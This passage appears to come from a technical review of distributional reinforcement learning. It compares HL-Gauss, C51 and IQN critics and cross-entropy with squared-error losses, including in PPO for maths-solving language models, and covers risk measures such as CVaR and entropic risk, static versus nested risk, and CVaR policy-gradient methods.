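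HL-Gauss, which Imani and White proposed for ordinary regression in 2018, spreads the target more widely. It centres a bell curve with standard deviation σ on y and gives each bin the area of the curve that falls inside it:

pᵢ = Φ((zᵢ + w/2 − y) / σ) − Φ((zᵢ − w/2 − y) / σ),

where w is the width of a bin and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Farebrother and colleagues normally set σ to 0.75w. A target of 2.8 then puts about 0.48 on bin 3, 0.30 on bin 2, 0.16 on bin 4 and most of the rest on bin 1. The mean remains about 2.8.

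This spread does not describe the possible returns. From the toll gate before the risky route, a C51 critic with a wide enough range learns two peaks, at 8 and −19. An HL-Gauss critic learns a single bump around the mean of 6.65.

On 60 Atari games, with five runs per game, HL-Gauss had the highest interquartile mean, followed by C51, squared error and two-hot. HL-Gauss should have lost to C51 if C51's advantage came from representing both peaks, so this result suggests the advantage comes from something else. HL-Gauss beat squared error on about three quarters of the games, and on half of them it scored at least 10% higher. Farebrother and colleagues also trained a network with the same softmax output on squared error and found no gain, so the histogram format alone does not explain the improvement.

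The spread of the target seems to matter as well as cross-entropy, because two-hot also uses cross-entropy but did worse than squared error. In a test on 13 games, many values of σ beat two-hot, and the best σ was about the same however many bins the network had. This suggests that the network benefits from targets that treat nearby returns as similar. C51's targets are also spread out, partly because of real randomness and partly because of its projection. The artificial spread from the projection makes C51 a poor description of deterministic games, but it may have helped its scores.

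The gains also held in larger networks. When one policy played 63 variants of Asteroids, performance with squared error fell sharply as the network grew beyond a moderate size, while performance with HL-Gauss improved slightly. An HL-Gauss network with 80 million parameters, trained on recorded play from 40 games, scored about 45% higher than the best earlier result, although each configuration was run only once. In simulated robot manipulation, HL-Gauss reached a peak performance 67% higher than squared error did.

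### Noise and moving targets

Farebrother and colleagues then looked for the conditions under which cross-entropy helps. They added random amounts to the rewards in a fixed set of recorded games, and performance fell more slowly with HL-Gauss than with squared error as the noise grew. They also removed a standard source of randomness from Atari, in which the game repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.25. In these deterministic games, HL-Gauss and squared error did about equally well. One figure caption wrongly puts HL-Gauss ahead only in deterministic games, since HL-Gauss also did better in the main comparison, where actions did repeat.

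Both methods beat C51 in the deterministic games. This casts some doubt on the original C51 result, which also came from deterministic games. DQN's older optimiser probably accounted for a good part of C51's original lead over DQN.

The critic must also fit targets that keep changing as the policy improves. When Farebrother and colleagues removed most of this change, by using recorded data and estimating only the value of the policy that had collected it, most of HL-Gauss's advantage disappeared. In an artificial test, networks had to predict numbers from images while the numbers rose in steps from around 0 to around 32. The network trained on squared error gradually lost its ability to fit new targets quickly, while the ones trained by classification largely kept it.

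Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025) showed in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* that cross-entropy can help even without a deep network. One of their proofs uses an example that can be illustrated with 100 samples. Suppose 99 come from a common situation that is always worth 0.995, and one comes from a rare situation that is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability and happens to be 0 this time. The learner must choose between the correct predictor, which gives 0.995 for the common situation and 0.5 for the rare one, and a distorted predictor, which gives 0.962 and 0.

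Under squared error, the correct predictor has a total loss of 0.25, all from the rare sample, and the distorted one has a loss of 0.11. The learner therefore picks the distorted predictor, which is slightly wrong in the situation that occurs 99% of the time. Under the binary form of cross-entropy, the avoidable loss is 0.69 for the correct predictor and 2.35 for the distorted one, so the learner picks the correct one. Cross-entropy penalizes small errors near the ends of the range more heavily than squared error does, so its theoretical advantage is greatest when the best policy earns nearly the maximum possible return.

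Ayoub and colleagues compared two cross-entropy losses with squared error on a balancing task with linear features. With few features, the cross-entropy losses led to fewer failures, and with more features all three performed similarly. This qualifies the finding of Lyle and colleagues that gains need a deep network, though the evidence comes from one small task. It also suggests that the gain comes from the loss rather than from predicting a distribution, since binary cross-entropy works with a critic that predicts a single number.

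### Newer agents and language models

Categorical critics are now common in strong agents for continuous control. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Zhuang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) uses two such agents as baselines, SimbaV2 and BRC ("bigger, regularized, categorical"). SimbaV2 normalises the features and weights of a large critic. Both agents learn a C51-style histogram with cross-entropy. Zhuang and colleagues change which of the critic's weights are trained but keep the categorical loss throughout, so their experiments do not measure how much that loss contributes.

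*Start Classifying* (2026) isolates the effect of the critic's loss in language models trained with PPO to solve mathematics problems. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, without discounting, so the value of a partial answer is its probability of ending up correct. The experiment replaces the critic's single output with 101 bins and its squared-error loss with cross-entropy. The policy update still uses only the mean of the predicted distribution. The scores below are the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, over 256 attempts per problem, averaged over five sets of competition problems.

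| Critic | Average score |
|---|---|
| Squared error (ordinary PPO) | 15.88 |
| Two bins, correct or incorrect | 15.50 |
| One-hot (nearest bin only) | 14.86 |
| Two-hot | 17.55 |
| HL-Gauss, σ = 0.75w | 18.74 |
| HL-Gauss, σ = w | 17.00 |
| HL-Gauss, σ = 2w | 16.48 |

HL-Gauss also raised pass@256, the probability that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, from 38.48% to 48.06%. It raised the average score from 15.33 to 17.18 on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and from 44.91 to 47.13 when a model answered questions using a search engine.

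When every return is 0 or 1, the mean determines the whole distribution, so these gains must come from how the critic learns, not from extra information in the distribution. The critics' errors are consistent with this. For half-written answers with less than a 50% chance of success, the mean squared error in the predicted probability was 0.296 with the ordinary critic and 0.121 with HL-Gauss. The ordinary critic tended to overestimate these answers' chances of success. If the true chance is 0.1 and the critic predicts 0.6, a success gets an advantage of 0.4 instead of 0.9, and the policy learns too little from it.

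*Start Classifying* also emphasises that HL-Gauss made the average advantages of correct and incorrect answers almost equal in size (0.458 and −0.466, compared with 0.227 and −0.597 without it). This is weaker evidence, because with a perfectly calibrated critic the two are equal in size only if half of the attempts succeed.

The ranking of the controls is less certain than it looks in the table. Since the targets are always 0 or 1, the two-bin, one-hot and two-hot critics have to learn almost the same thing, yet their scores range from 14.86 to 17.55. The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars, so some of this spread could be noise. HL-Gauss also falls below two-hot when σ is larger. The overall gain is more convincing because it appears on two models and several kinds of task.

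### The case for the distribution

Sun, Jiang and Kong (2022), in *How Does Value Distribution in Distributional Reinforcement Learning Help Optimization?*, attribute more of the improvement to the distribution, but part of their argument is about the loss. The gradient of squared error grows in proportion to the error, so one very wrong prediction can cause a very large update, whereas the gradient of cross-entropy on a histogram has a fixed upper limit. This limit applies to HL-Gauss as much as to C51.

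The other part concerns the shape of the target. Sun and colleagues split the return distribution into a spike at the mean and a remainder. If the network can represent the remainder well, the number of samples needed to reduce the gradient to a small size τ falls from order 1/τ⁴ to order 1/τ². For τ = 0.1, it falls from 10,000 to 100, ignoring constants. If the network represents the remainder badly, training may settle at a worse solution. However, the proof adapts an analysis of label smoothing, which spreads targets artificially, so it may explain the success of HL-Gauss just as well as that of a true return distribution.

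Their experiments are harder to explain by cross-entropy. On each of eight simulated control tasks, an actor-critic agent scored higher with an IQN critic than with an ordinary one, although IQN uses neither a softmax over returns nor cross-entropy. The C51 critic, which uses both, scored lower than the ordinary critic on three tasks, even though its gradients with respect to the state were much smaller on all eight. Sun and colleagues suspect that C51 represented the returns less accurately than IQN. Another possibility is that the quantile loss helps by limiting the influence of extreme targets, whether or not the agent needs the quantiles. The experiments cannot distinguish between these two explanations because they did not include an HL-Gauss critic.

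DisPPO (2026) also applies quantile critics to language models, using quantile regression within PPO to learn the full distribution of returns. *Start Classifying* describes DisPPO but does not compare its own method with it. A comparison would be most informative on tasks with graded rewards, where answers with the same mean return can have different return distributions.

### What to try first

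When only the average return matters, HL-Gauss is the best first choice. It leaves the rest of the agent unchanged, and the histogram conversion takes about ten lines of code. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the larger output layer accounts for less than 0.01% of the total. A σ of 0.75 times the bin width is a sensible starting value, but the language-model results suggest that other values are worth testing.

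The range of bins should extend slightly beyond the possible returns. With rewards of 0 and 1, a range of exactly 0 to 1 would cut off half of any bell curve centred on 0 or 1, so *Start Classifying* used −0.1 to 1.1. The builder should keep a squared-error critic as a baseline and run both critics several times, especially if the environment is nearly deterministic or the policy is fixed, since the Atari tests found little advantage in those cases. For continuous control, an IQN critic is a reasonable second candidate, based on the results of Sun and colleagues.

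HL-Gauss is the wrong choice if the agent will later have to avoid risk, because its histogram contains no sign of the accident.

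## Choosing a risk measure

Even with an accurate distributional critic, the designer has to decide how much the accident on the risky route should count. A risk measure expresses this decision by reducing the return distribution to one number, which the agent maximises instead of the mean. The safe route scores 8 under every measure in this section because its return never varies. The risky route can score anything from −20 to 10, depending on the measure and its parameter.

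### The main risk measures

The simplest approach subtracts a penalty for variance from the mean:

E[G] − (λ/2) Var(G).

The risky route has a variance of 42.75, so with λ = 0.1 it scores about 6.36. This penalty counts returns above the mean as heavily as returns below it. If each trip on the safe route came with a free lottery ticket that pays 100 with probability 0.01, the mean would rise from 8 to 9, but the variance would rise from 0 to 99 and the score would fall from 8 to 4.05, so the agent would refuse the ticket. Rigter gives this failure as a reason to avoid the measure. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) shows that mean-variance belongs to a better-behaved family of measures as long as no return exceeds the mean by more than a fixed amount. With λ = 0.1 that amount is 10, and winning the lottery gives a return 99 above the mean.

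CVaR at level α averages the worst fraction α of returns. The worst tenth of risky trips is half accidents and half ordinary trips, so CVaR at 10% is (−20 + 10)/2 = −5. An equivalent formula will be useful later:

CVaR_α(G) = max over b of { b − (1/α) E[max(b − G, 0)] }.

The expectation is the average shortfall below a target b, and the best target is the α-quantile of the return. For the risky route, b is 10 and the average shortfall is 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, so the result is again 10 − 1.5/0.1 = −5. CVaR depends only on the tail, so the lottery ticket adds nothing to the safe route's score. The quantile, called value at risk (VaR), does not depend on how bad the outcomes below it are. At 10%, the risky route's VaR is 10, and it would still be 10 if the penalty for an accident were 20,000.

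The entropic objective, (1/β) log E[exp(β × return)], takes every outcome into account. At β = −0.1 the risky route scores

−10 log(0.95e⁻¹ + 0.05e²) ≈ 3.30.

The accident accounts for just over half of the sum in brackets, although its probability is only 5%. For β close to zero, the entropic value is approximately the mean plus (β/2) times the variance, which gives the 6.36 found above. The approximation is poor here because the accident is so far from the mean.

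The main drawback of β is that its effect depends on the units of reward. If the designer multiplied all rewards by ten and left β at −0.1, the risky route would score about −170, or −17 in the old units.

Distortion measures change the probabilities and leave the returns alone. For the risky route, this means replacing the accident probability of 0.05 with some other number q, which gives a score of 10 − 30q. CVaR at 10% uses q = 0.5. Spectral measures are the risk-averse members of this family. They take a weighted average of the quantiles,

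∫₀¹ F⁻¹(u) φ(u) du,

where the weights φ integrate to 1 and never increase from worse outcomes to better ones. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, use the fact that any such measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels. Giving equal weight to the mean and to CVaR at 10%, for example, scores the risky route at 1.75. Without the restriction on φ, the family also includes VaR and a weighting from psychology that exaggerates rare windfalls as well as rare disasters.

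| Measure | Risky route | Safe route with lottery ticket | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.5 | 9 | all variation |
| Mean-variance, λ = 0.1 | 6.36 | 4.05 | whether a surprise is good or bad |
| VaR at 10% | 10 | 8 | the size of losses in the tail |
| CVaR at 10% | −5 | 8 | everything above the tail |
| Entropic, β = −0.1 | 3.30 | 8.10 | nothing, but it depends on reward units |
| Half mean, half CVaR at 10% | 1.75 | 8.5 | nothing, but it needs two settings |

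Many researchers use only coherent measures, which satisfy four conditions. A gamble with a higher return in every scenario must not score lower. Adding a fixed amount to every return must raise the score by that amount, and doubling every return must double the score. Two gambles taken together must score at least the sum of their separate scores, so that diversification never counts as a risk. Spectral measures, including CVaR, meet all four conditions. The entropic objective fails the doubling condition, and VaR fails the last one. At a level of 6%, one trip on the risky route has a VaR of 10, but two independent trips have a combined VaR of −10, less than the sum of 20, because the chance of at least one accident is almost 10%.

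Coherence also has a statistical drawback. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, prove that a tiny amount of contamination in the data can change a large class of coherent measures by any amount, whereas it barely changes VaR. If one record in a thousand for the safe route wrongly shows a return of −10,000, CVaR at 10% falls from 8 to about −92 and VaR stays at 8. Some authors consider this sensitivity an advantage, since CVaR would react in the same way to a real disaster. Whether it is an advantage depends on how much the designer trusts the extreme values in the data.

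### Static and nested risk

When rewards arrive over several steps, the designer can apply the risk measure once to the whole return (static risk) or at every step (nested risk). Suppose two independent steps each give a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. The total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. At α = 0.5, the worst half of the totals is made up equally of 0s and 1s, so static CVaR is 0.5. Nested CVaR first takes the worst half of the second step's reward, which is 0. It then adds this to the first step's reward and takes the worst half again, which also gives 0.

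The gap grows with the number of steps. Over 100 steps the static value is about 46, while the nested value is still 0, the total if every coin landed badly. Nested CVaR also depends on when the agent learns the outcomes. If both payments arrived in a single step, its value would be 0.5, even though the total has the same distribution. A robot's designer could therefore change the objective just by having the robot make decisions twice as often.

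With the entropic objective the two approaches agree. At β = −1 each coin is worth about 0.38 and the pair 0.76, whether one evaluates them together or in turn, because the exponential of a sum is a product. Without discounting, this leads to a close relative of the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of (1/β) log E[exp(β(r + V(s′)))].

*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan et al., 2025) describes the entropic objective as the only non-linear one with such a recursion. Shapiro and Li report that, among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of returns, only the mean and the worst case can be both static and nested.

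Discounting complicates even the entropic case. It multiplies later returns by smaller and smaller factors, which has the same effect on the agent's choices as moving β towards zero, so the best action in a given state may change over time. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) avoids this by dropping the discount, and proves that a policy that depends only on the current state can then be optimal for tasks that eventually end.

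### Plans abandoned midway

A plan that is optimal under static CVaR at the start may no longer be optimal when the agent re-evaluates it partway through. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) give an example with α = 0.1. The agent receives 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise lands in state B. There it can stop and receive 0, or gamble and receive 1 with probability 0.9 or −2 with probability 0.1.

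From the start, the worst 10% of runs are exactly those that pass through B. Planning to gamble there gives a CVaR of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, while planning to stop gives 0, so gambling is better. But if the agent reaches B and recomputes CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes from there, gambling gives −2, so the agent stops. The decision changes because the loss has a probability of 1 in 100 from the start but 1 in 10 from B.

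An agent behaves like this if it applies the same CVaR level to its critic's predictions in every state, which is the most obvious way to use a distributional critic. Moghimi and Ku point out that the resulting policy optimizes neither static nor nested risk.

Gagne and Dayan compared three kinds of agent in a grid with an exit worth 3 on the right, an exit worth −2 on the left and a drop worth −15 along the bottom. Any move could push the agent downwards, and moves to the right were twice as likely to. At α = 0.18, the agent that kept to its original plan headed for the +3 exit from every square. The agent that re-applied α = 0.18 set out for the +3 exit but turned back once it had slipped to a lower row. The nested agent went straight to the −2 exit. At much higher or lower values of α, the three behaved more alike.

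Time consistency rules out such reversals. *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea, 2022) states the condition for costs. If two plans cost the same until some later time, and the first is no riskier from then on, the first must be no riskier now. Under mild conditions, only nested measures are time-consistent, as *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) also explains.

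That does not make a static plan wrong. Whether a plan is consistent depends on the risk measures used to judge later choices, and Shapiro and Li show that, for almost any sensible policy, one can construct later measures that make it consistent. In the example, the original plan is consistent if the agent raises α from 0.1 to 1 when it reaches B. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) notes that static CVaR generally corresponds to a level that varies over time like this, but that the sequence of levels is hard to derive. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) adds that a static measure can have several sets of step-by-step equations, each with its own notion of consistency.

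In practice, a trained policy with fixed weights will keep following its original plan, so the question is whether the people affected would still accept its behaviour partway through. A patient who has already had one bad result may object to a risky treatment even if it was part of the best plan at the outset.

### Remembering past rewards

Under static CVaR, the best action can also depend on rewards the agent has already received. Suppose α = 0.5 and the agent receives 0 or 20 with equal probability before choosing between the safe and risky routes. Always taking the safe route and always taking the risky route both give a CVaR of 8. The best policy takes the risky route after a 0 and the safe route after a 20, which gives a CVaR of 8.5.

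After a 0, the agent should gamble, because the run will be in the worst half anyway and the best it can do is maximise its mean return. After a 20, it should take the safe route, which brings the total to 28, well above the worst half, whereas an accident would reduce it to 0. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot distinguish the two cases, because the choice of routes is the same in both.

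Adding the accumulated reward to the state solves this problem. Once the target b from the CVaR formula is fixed, the agent has the ordinary task of minimising its average shortfall below b. In the example, the right target is 10. After a 0, the average shortfall is 1.5 on the risky route and 2 on the safe route, so the agent correctly takes the risky one. After a 20, the average shortfall is 0.5 on the risky route and 0 on the safe route, so it correctly takes the safe one. With discounting, the agent must also know the discount factor reached so far.

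Bastani, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a policy needs only the current state and accumulated reward to be optimal for any objective that weights the quantiles of the return, not only CVaR. But tracking the accumulated reward enlarges the state space. They round it to a grid, and in a task of 100 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, keeping the error to at most 1 requires a spacing of about 0.01, which turns each original state into about 10,000. A neural network can instead take the accumulated reward as an extra input, but it still has to learn how to use it, and the right b still has to be found.

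### Tracking the risk level

Another idea is to track the risk level itself, as in the example where α rose from 0.1 to 1 at B. After each step the agent gets a new level, and the levels of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the current one. Because levels lie between 0 and 1, a grid is easy to choose. A 2015 method based on this idea was supposed to find the best policy for every starting level in a single computation, and many later algorithms adopted it.

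Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the method can fail no matter how fine the grid is. In their counterexample, α is 0.5 and the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. The second state always gives a reward of 10. In the first, the agent can choose a certain reward of 0 or a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. The overall CVaR is 0 with the certain reward and −14 with the gamble, so the best possible value is 0, but the method returns 4.

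The error comes from letting the agent pick its action after seeing the risk level. The method gives the first state a level of 0.6, where the two actions tie. If the agent takes the certain 0, the worst half of its runs are the ones that begin in this state, so the level there should be 1. But at level 1, the policy would gamble. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, identify this kind of contradiction as the general cause. The method gives a policy's true CVaR if one can assign risk levels that match both its worst runs and the actions it takes at those levels. Otherwise, the value it gives is too high.

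They also prove that even a better algorithm could not find a single policy that works for all starting levels. In a three-action variant of the same example, starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a level of 0.5 in one state, but each requires a different action there. They advise training a separate policy for each target level.

Tracking the level still evaluates a fixed policy correctly if the policy ignores the level, and Hau and colleagues prove that a corrected version works for optimising VaR. Methods that use accumulated reward are unaffected. But the failure casts some doubt on the grid experiment above, because Gagne and Dayan used the 2015 method to compute the policy of the agent that kept to its plan.

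### The price of nested measures

Nested measures need neither a running total nor a changing risk level, and the best policy depends only on the current state. But they can be extremely cautious. Gagne and Dayan extended their example so that a chain of three further steps, each with probability 0.1, could lead from B to a return of −5. The probability of that return from the start is 1 in 10,000. At α = 0.1 the nested agent treats each of those steps as certain, so it prefers a guaranteed return of −4 to a choice that returns 2 nine times out of ten.

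A milder level helps. For the pair of coins, nested CVaR at a level of two thirds matches the static value of 0.5, and for 100 coins the matching level is about 0.93. These levels are specific to the coins, and in a realistic task nobody knows the right conversion in advance. Marthe and colleagues consider nested measures a poor approximation to static ones for this reason, and hard to interpret.

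### Why a different reward function is not enough

The theorem by Skalse and Abate described earlier shows that, for exponential, logarithmic, power and quadratic utilities, a designer cannot in general avoid all this by choosing rewards that make an ordinary agent cautious. In the same paper, they find that ordinary rewards also cannot in general express a rule such as "keep the expected damage below a limit, then go as fast as possible".

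The example with a first reward of 0 or 20 helps explain why. Whatever rewards the designer attaches to the two routes, the first reward adds the same amount to both totals, so it cannot make the agent prefer one route after a 20 and the other after a 0.

Once the state includes the accumulated reward y, the designer can replace each reward r with u(y + r) − u(y), where u is the utility function. Without discounting, these new rewards add up to the utility of the whole return, apart from a constant, so an ordinary algorithm can maximise expected utility. For CVaR, the designer must also find the target b, which depends on the policy. With the right b, maximising the shortfall reward gives the best policy for CVaR, but the shortfall reward may rank worse policies in a different order from CVaR.

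### Choosing a measure and its parameter

If the designer has ruled out the mean and a single threshold must not be crossed, the natural choice is the probability of crossing it. Marthe and colleagues give the example of a farmer who asks how likely the harvest is to fall below two tons. This measure is safe only if a harvest just below two tons has much the same consequences as a total failure.

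In most other cases where the size of a loss matters, static CVaR is the best starting point because its parameter is easy to interpret. The level should be well above the probability of the disaster. At 5% or less, the risky route scores −20 no matter how good its ordinary trips are, so the agent has no reason to improve them. Calculating the level at which the decision changes shows whether the exact setting matters. For levels α of at least 5%, the risky route's CVaR is 10 − 1.5/α, so the safe route wins at any level below 75%, and choosing 5% or 20% leads to the same decision.

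Several policies can share the best CVaR. Rigter suggests choosing the one with the highest mean. A mixture of the mean and CVaR has a similar effect and is easier to train on, but it may give up some CVaR for a better mean.

The entropic objective is preferable when the task has many steps and keeping a running total is impractical. To set β, the designer can choose a gamble that people understand and find the β at which the gamble is worth the same as a certain return. The two routes have equal value at about β = −0.02, so anyone who clearly prefers the safe one needs a more negative β. If the rewards are later multiplied by ten, β must be divided by ten.

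When the environment is known and small enough, one does not have to guess β. Marthe and colleagues prove that only finitely many policies are optimal as β varies, and they give an efficient way to find them all. One can then compare the CVaR or threshold probabilities of these policies directly. The best of them may not be the best policy overall, and the bounds behind the method can be loose when there are few possible outcomes. For the risky route at 10%, for example, the entropic bound on CVaR is about −16.6, while the true value is −5.

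Nested measures suit tasks such as portfolio management, in which somebody has to justify each decision when making it. The level should then be much closer to 1 than for static CVaR, and the designer should recheck it whenever the step length changes.

The risk parameter can also be estimated from people's choices. Gagne and Dayan fitted a CVaR model to 792 people playing a game with small rewards. The model described about 40% of them better than a model based on the mean did, and many of these people had an α below 0.2. In simulations, the correlation between true and estimated α was 0.71, which is too low to set α for one patient from a single session.

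## Training a risk-sensitive policy

To train a policy that scores well on a chosen risk measure, the designer can update it only on the agent's worst episodes, apply the measure to the predictions of a distributional critic, or learn a critic for the entropic objective directly. Each method can produce an agent that gets less reward than a risk-neutral one and is no safer.

### Updating on the worst episodes

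Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the CVaR policy gradient. Each update has four steps:

1. Run N episodes with the current policy.
2. Sort them by return and use the return at position αN from the bottom as an estimate q of the α-quantile.
3. Discard every episode with a return above q.
4. Move the policy's parameters a small step in the direction

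(1/αN) Σᵢ (Gᵢ − q) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where Gᵢ is the return of episode i and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of the action taken at step t.

The weight Gᵢ − q is never positive, so the update makes the actions in the remaining episodes less likely, especially those in the worst episodes.

In an ordinary policy gradient, one can subtract any constant from the return, but here the constant has to be q. Suppose the agent makes 200 trips, half on each route, and has five accidents. At α = 0.1, the worst 20 trips are the five accidents and 15 trips on the safe route. Since q is 8, those 15 trips have a weight of zero and each accident has a weight of −28, so the agent shifts towards the safe route. Lowering every return by 100 should make no difference. But if the designer forgot to subtract q, the accidents would then have a total weight of −600 and the 15 safe-route trips −1,380, so the agent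 would shift towards the risky route. Tamar and colleagues show that omitting q can cause an arbitrarily large error, even with unlimited data.

The method was tested on Tetris, with extra points for clearing several lines at once and a CVaR level of α = 0.05. It gave a lower average score but a better CVaR than an ordinary policy gradient. Over 10,000 games with each final policy, the CVaR policy had clearly fewer very low scores. It mostly avoided building deep wells, which earn many points when a piece fills them but raise the stack dangerously high.

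The method needs a lot of data. At α = 0.05, the update uses only five of 100 episodes, and the best of those five has a weight of zero because it defines q. One remedy is importance sampling, which generates more bad episodes and gives each one less weight to compensate. In Tetris at α = 0.01, importance sampling made training more than twice as fast.

### When the agent never learns from success

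A more serious problem is that the update discards the best episodes. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls this "blindness to success" and demonstrates it in a maze. The agent loses one point per step, up to 32, and gains 16 for reaching the target. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard deducts an average of 32 points. This path has a better mean return than the long path but a worse CVaR.

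At α = 0.05, the standard method took the long path in up to half of its training episodes, but these were never among the worst 5%. In most updates, the worst episodes all reached neither the guard nor the target and had a return of −32, so their weights were all zero and the policy did not change.

If a quarter of all episodes share the lowest return, the update at α = 0.05 is zero unless fewer than 5% of the episodes in a batch happen to have that return. Greenberg and colleagues prove that with 400 episodes per batch, the chance of getting even one such batch in a million updates is below one in ten million. Larger batches do not help, because they are even less likely to meet this condition.

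Their remedy, CeSoR, has two parts. The first is a schedule that lowers α steadily from 1, where every episode counts, to the target over the first 80% of training. With a target of 0.05, α is still about 0.41 halfway through training. The second is a sampler that learns which conditions lead to low returns and generates more of them. If it raises the probability of a guard from 20% to 60%, for example, each episode with a guard gets a weight of 1/3 and each one without a guard gets a weight of 2.

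In the maze, the agent needed both the changing risk level and the sampler. With only the changing level it learned the short path, and with only the sampler it still failed to learn from successful episodes. Greenberg and colleagues say that the sampler keeps the agent risk-averse while the risk level is still high. But exact importance weights would cancel the extra pessimism on average, so the sampler may help mainly by making estimates of the rare tolls less noisy.

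They also trained agents to follow an erratic driver closely, with α = 0.01. CeSoR reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the baselines. The standard CVaR method had a worse CVaR than the ordinary policy gradient, which is not designed to avoid risk. CeSoR's main limitation is that it requires control over some of the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere.

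### Using every episode

Return capping uses all the episodes without controlling the environment. It replaces each return G with min(G, b) and maximises the mean, where b is the target from the CVaR formula. But b should be the α-quantile of the best policy's returns, which is unknown before training. For the two known routes at α = 0.1, the best policy always takes the safe route, so b should be 8. The capped mean is then 8 for the safe route and 6.6 for the risky one. With b = 10, the quantile of the risky route, the capped means would be 8 and 8.5, and the agent would choose the risky route.

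In *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, Luo and Delage (2026) add a second update to the ordinary CVaR gradient. CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below level α, and the second update is designed to raise those quantiles. It uses a critic that learns from every episode, so good episodes affect the policy too. Luo and Delage leave open whether this update converges from an arbitrary start, but the designer can reduce its weight to zero during training, leaving only the ordinary CVaR gradient.

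They compared several methods with only 20 episodes per update. In a lunar landing task, landing on the right added zero-mean noise with a standard deviation of 100, so a cautious agent should land on the left. Over ten training runs, only their method landed on the left almost every time, and it also had the best CVaR at 20%. Return capping had nearly as high an average return but did not avoid the noise as reliably. In a maze with a similar noisy shortcut, the standard CVaR gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy.

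### Choosing actions with a distributional critic

With IQN, a designer can make the agent cautious without changing the network. To use CVaR at 10%, the agent draws the level τ from 0 to 0.1 instead of 0 to 1 when it evaluates an action. For the risky route, about half of the sampled returns are −20, so the average sampled return is about −5. The Wang transform, a milder alternative, replaces τ with Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + η), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and η is negative for a cautious agent. With η = −0.75, the accident's weight rises from 5% to about 19%, and the risky route scores about 4.4.

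Dabney and colleagues tested several such rules on six Atari games. On Asterix and Assault, both risk-averse policies scored well above standard IQN, which is risk-neutral. The more cautious one, CVaR at 10%, lost some performance on Qbert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking policy did clearly worse than standard IQN on three games.

These scores are all mean returns, so they show that caution can raise the average, but not whether it improved the worst games. Dabney and colleagues did not establish why the average rose, but they suggest that caution may help an agent stay alive longer, which brings more points in many games. Using low quantiles may also counteract the critic's tendency to overestimate returns, much as discarding high quantiles does in TQC.

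The IQN agent reapplies the same risk level in every state, which can make it abandon a good plan. In Gagne and Dayan's example, the agent plans to gamble in state B but stops when it gets there.

This rule doesn't optimise nested CVaR either, because IQN's critic passes back the whole distribution, whereas a nested critic would pass back only the CVaR of the next state. For the pair of coins described earlier, IQN's score is therefore the static value of 0.5, not the nested value of 0. The agent evaluates its policy by static CVaR but chooses later actions by a rule that may lower that CVaR.

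### Tracking a target

The correction is to carry forward a target return instead of a fixed risk level. The target b starts at the α-quantile of the return from the initial state. After each reward the agent updates it,

b ← (b − r)/γ,

and then chooses the action with the smallest average shortfall, E[max(b − Z(s, a), 0)], which it can calculate from the critic's quantiles. In Gagne and Dayan's example, b can be 1 at the start, and it is still 1 at B because the agent has received nothing and there is no discounting. The average shortfall is 0.3 for the gamble, which has a 10% chance of −2, and 1 for stopping with 0, so the agent gambles, as planned.

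Lim and Malik proposed a modified distributional update for CVaR in 2022. According to Luo and Delage, Lim and Malik showed that if some CVaR-optimal policy depends only on the current state, that policy's critic contains enough information to recover the best behaviour. Otherwise, the critic needs the target or the accumulated reward as an input. Luo and Delage left the method out of their comparison because it had not worked well in an earlier test. Tracking a target also does not prevent blindness to success, and Greenberg and colleagues found similar problems in distributional agents trained for CVaR.

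### Entropic critics

The entropic objective needs neither a target nor a running total, because its exponential form satisfies its own Bellman equation. If Z(s, a) is the average of exp(β × return), then without discounting

Z(s, a) = E[exp(βr) Z(s′, a′)].

The entropic value is (1/β) log Z(s, a).

Learning this value directly from samples gives biased estimates because of the logarithm. At β = −0.1, the risky route has an entropic value of 3.30. An estimate from a single trip equals that trip's return, so such estimates average 8.5, the ordinary mean, and the risk aversion disappears. With ten trips per estimate, the average is still about 5.2. Learning Z removes this bias because Z is a plain average.

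Learning Z has a different problem, which is that Z can be extremely small or large. At β = −1, a return of 100 gives a Z of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and a return of −100 gives 3 × 10⁴³, which is too large for 32-bit arithmetic. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) demonstrated this on a pole-balancing task. With negative β, the values and gradients were almost zero, and with positive β they were orders of magnitude too large. Only one of the four tested values of β led to an optimal policy.

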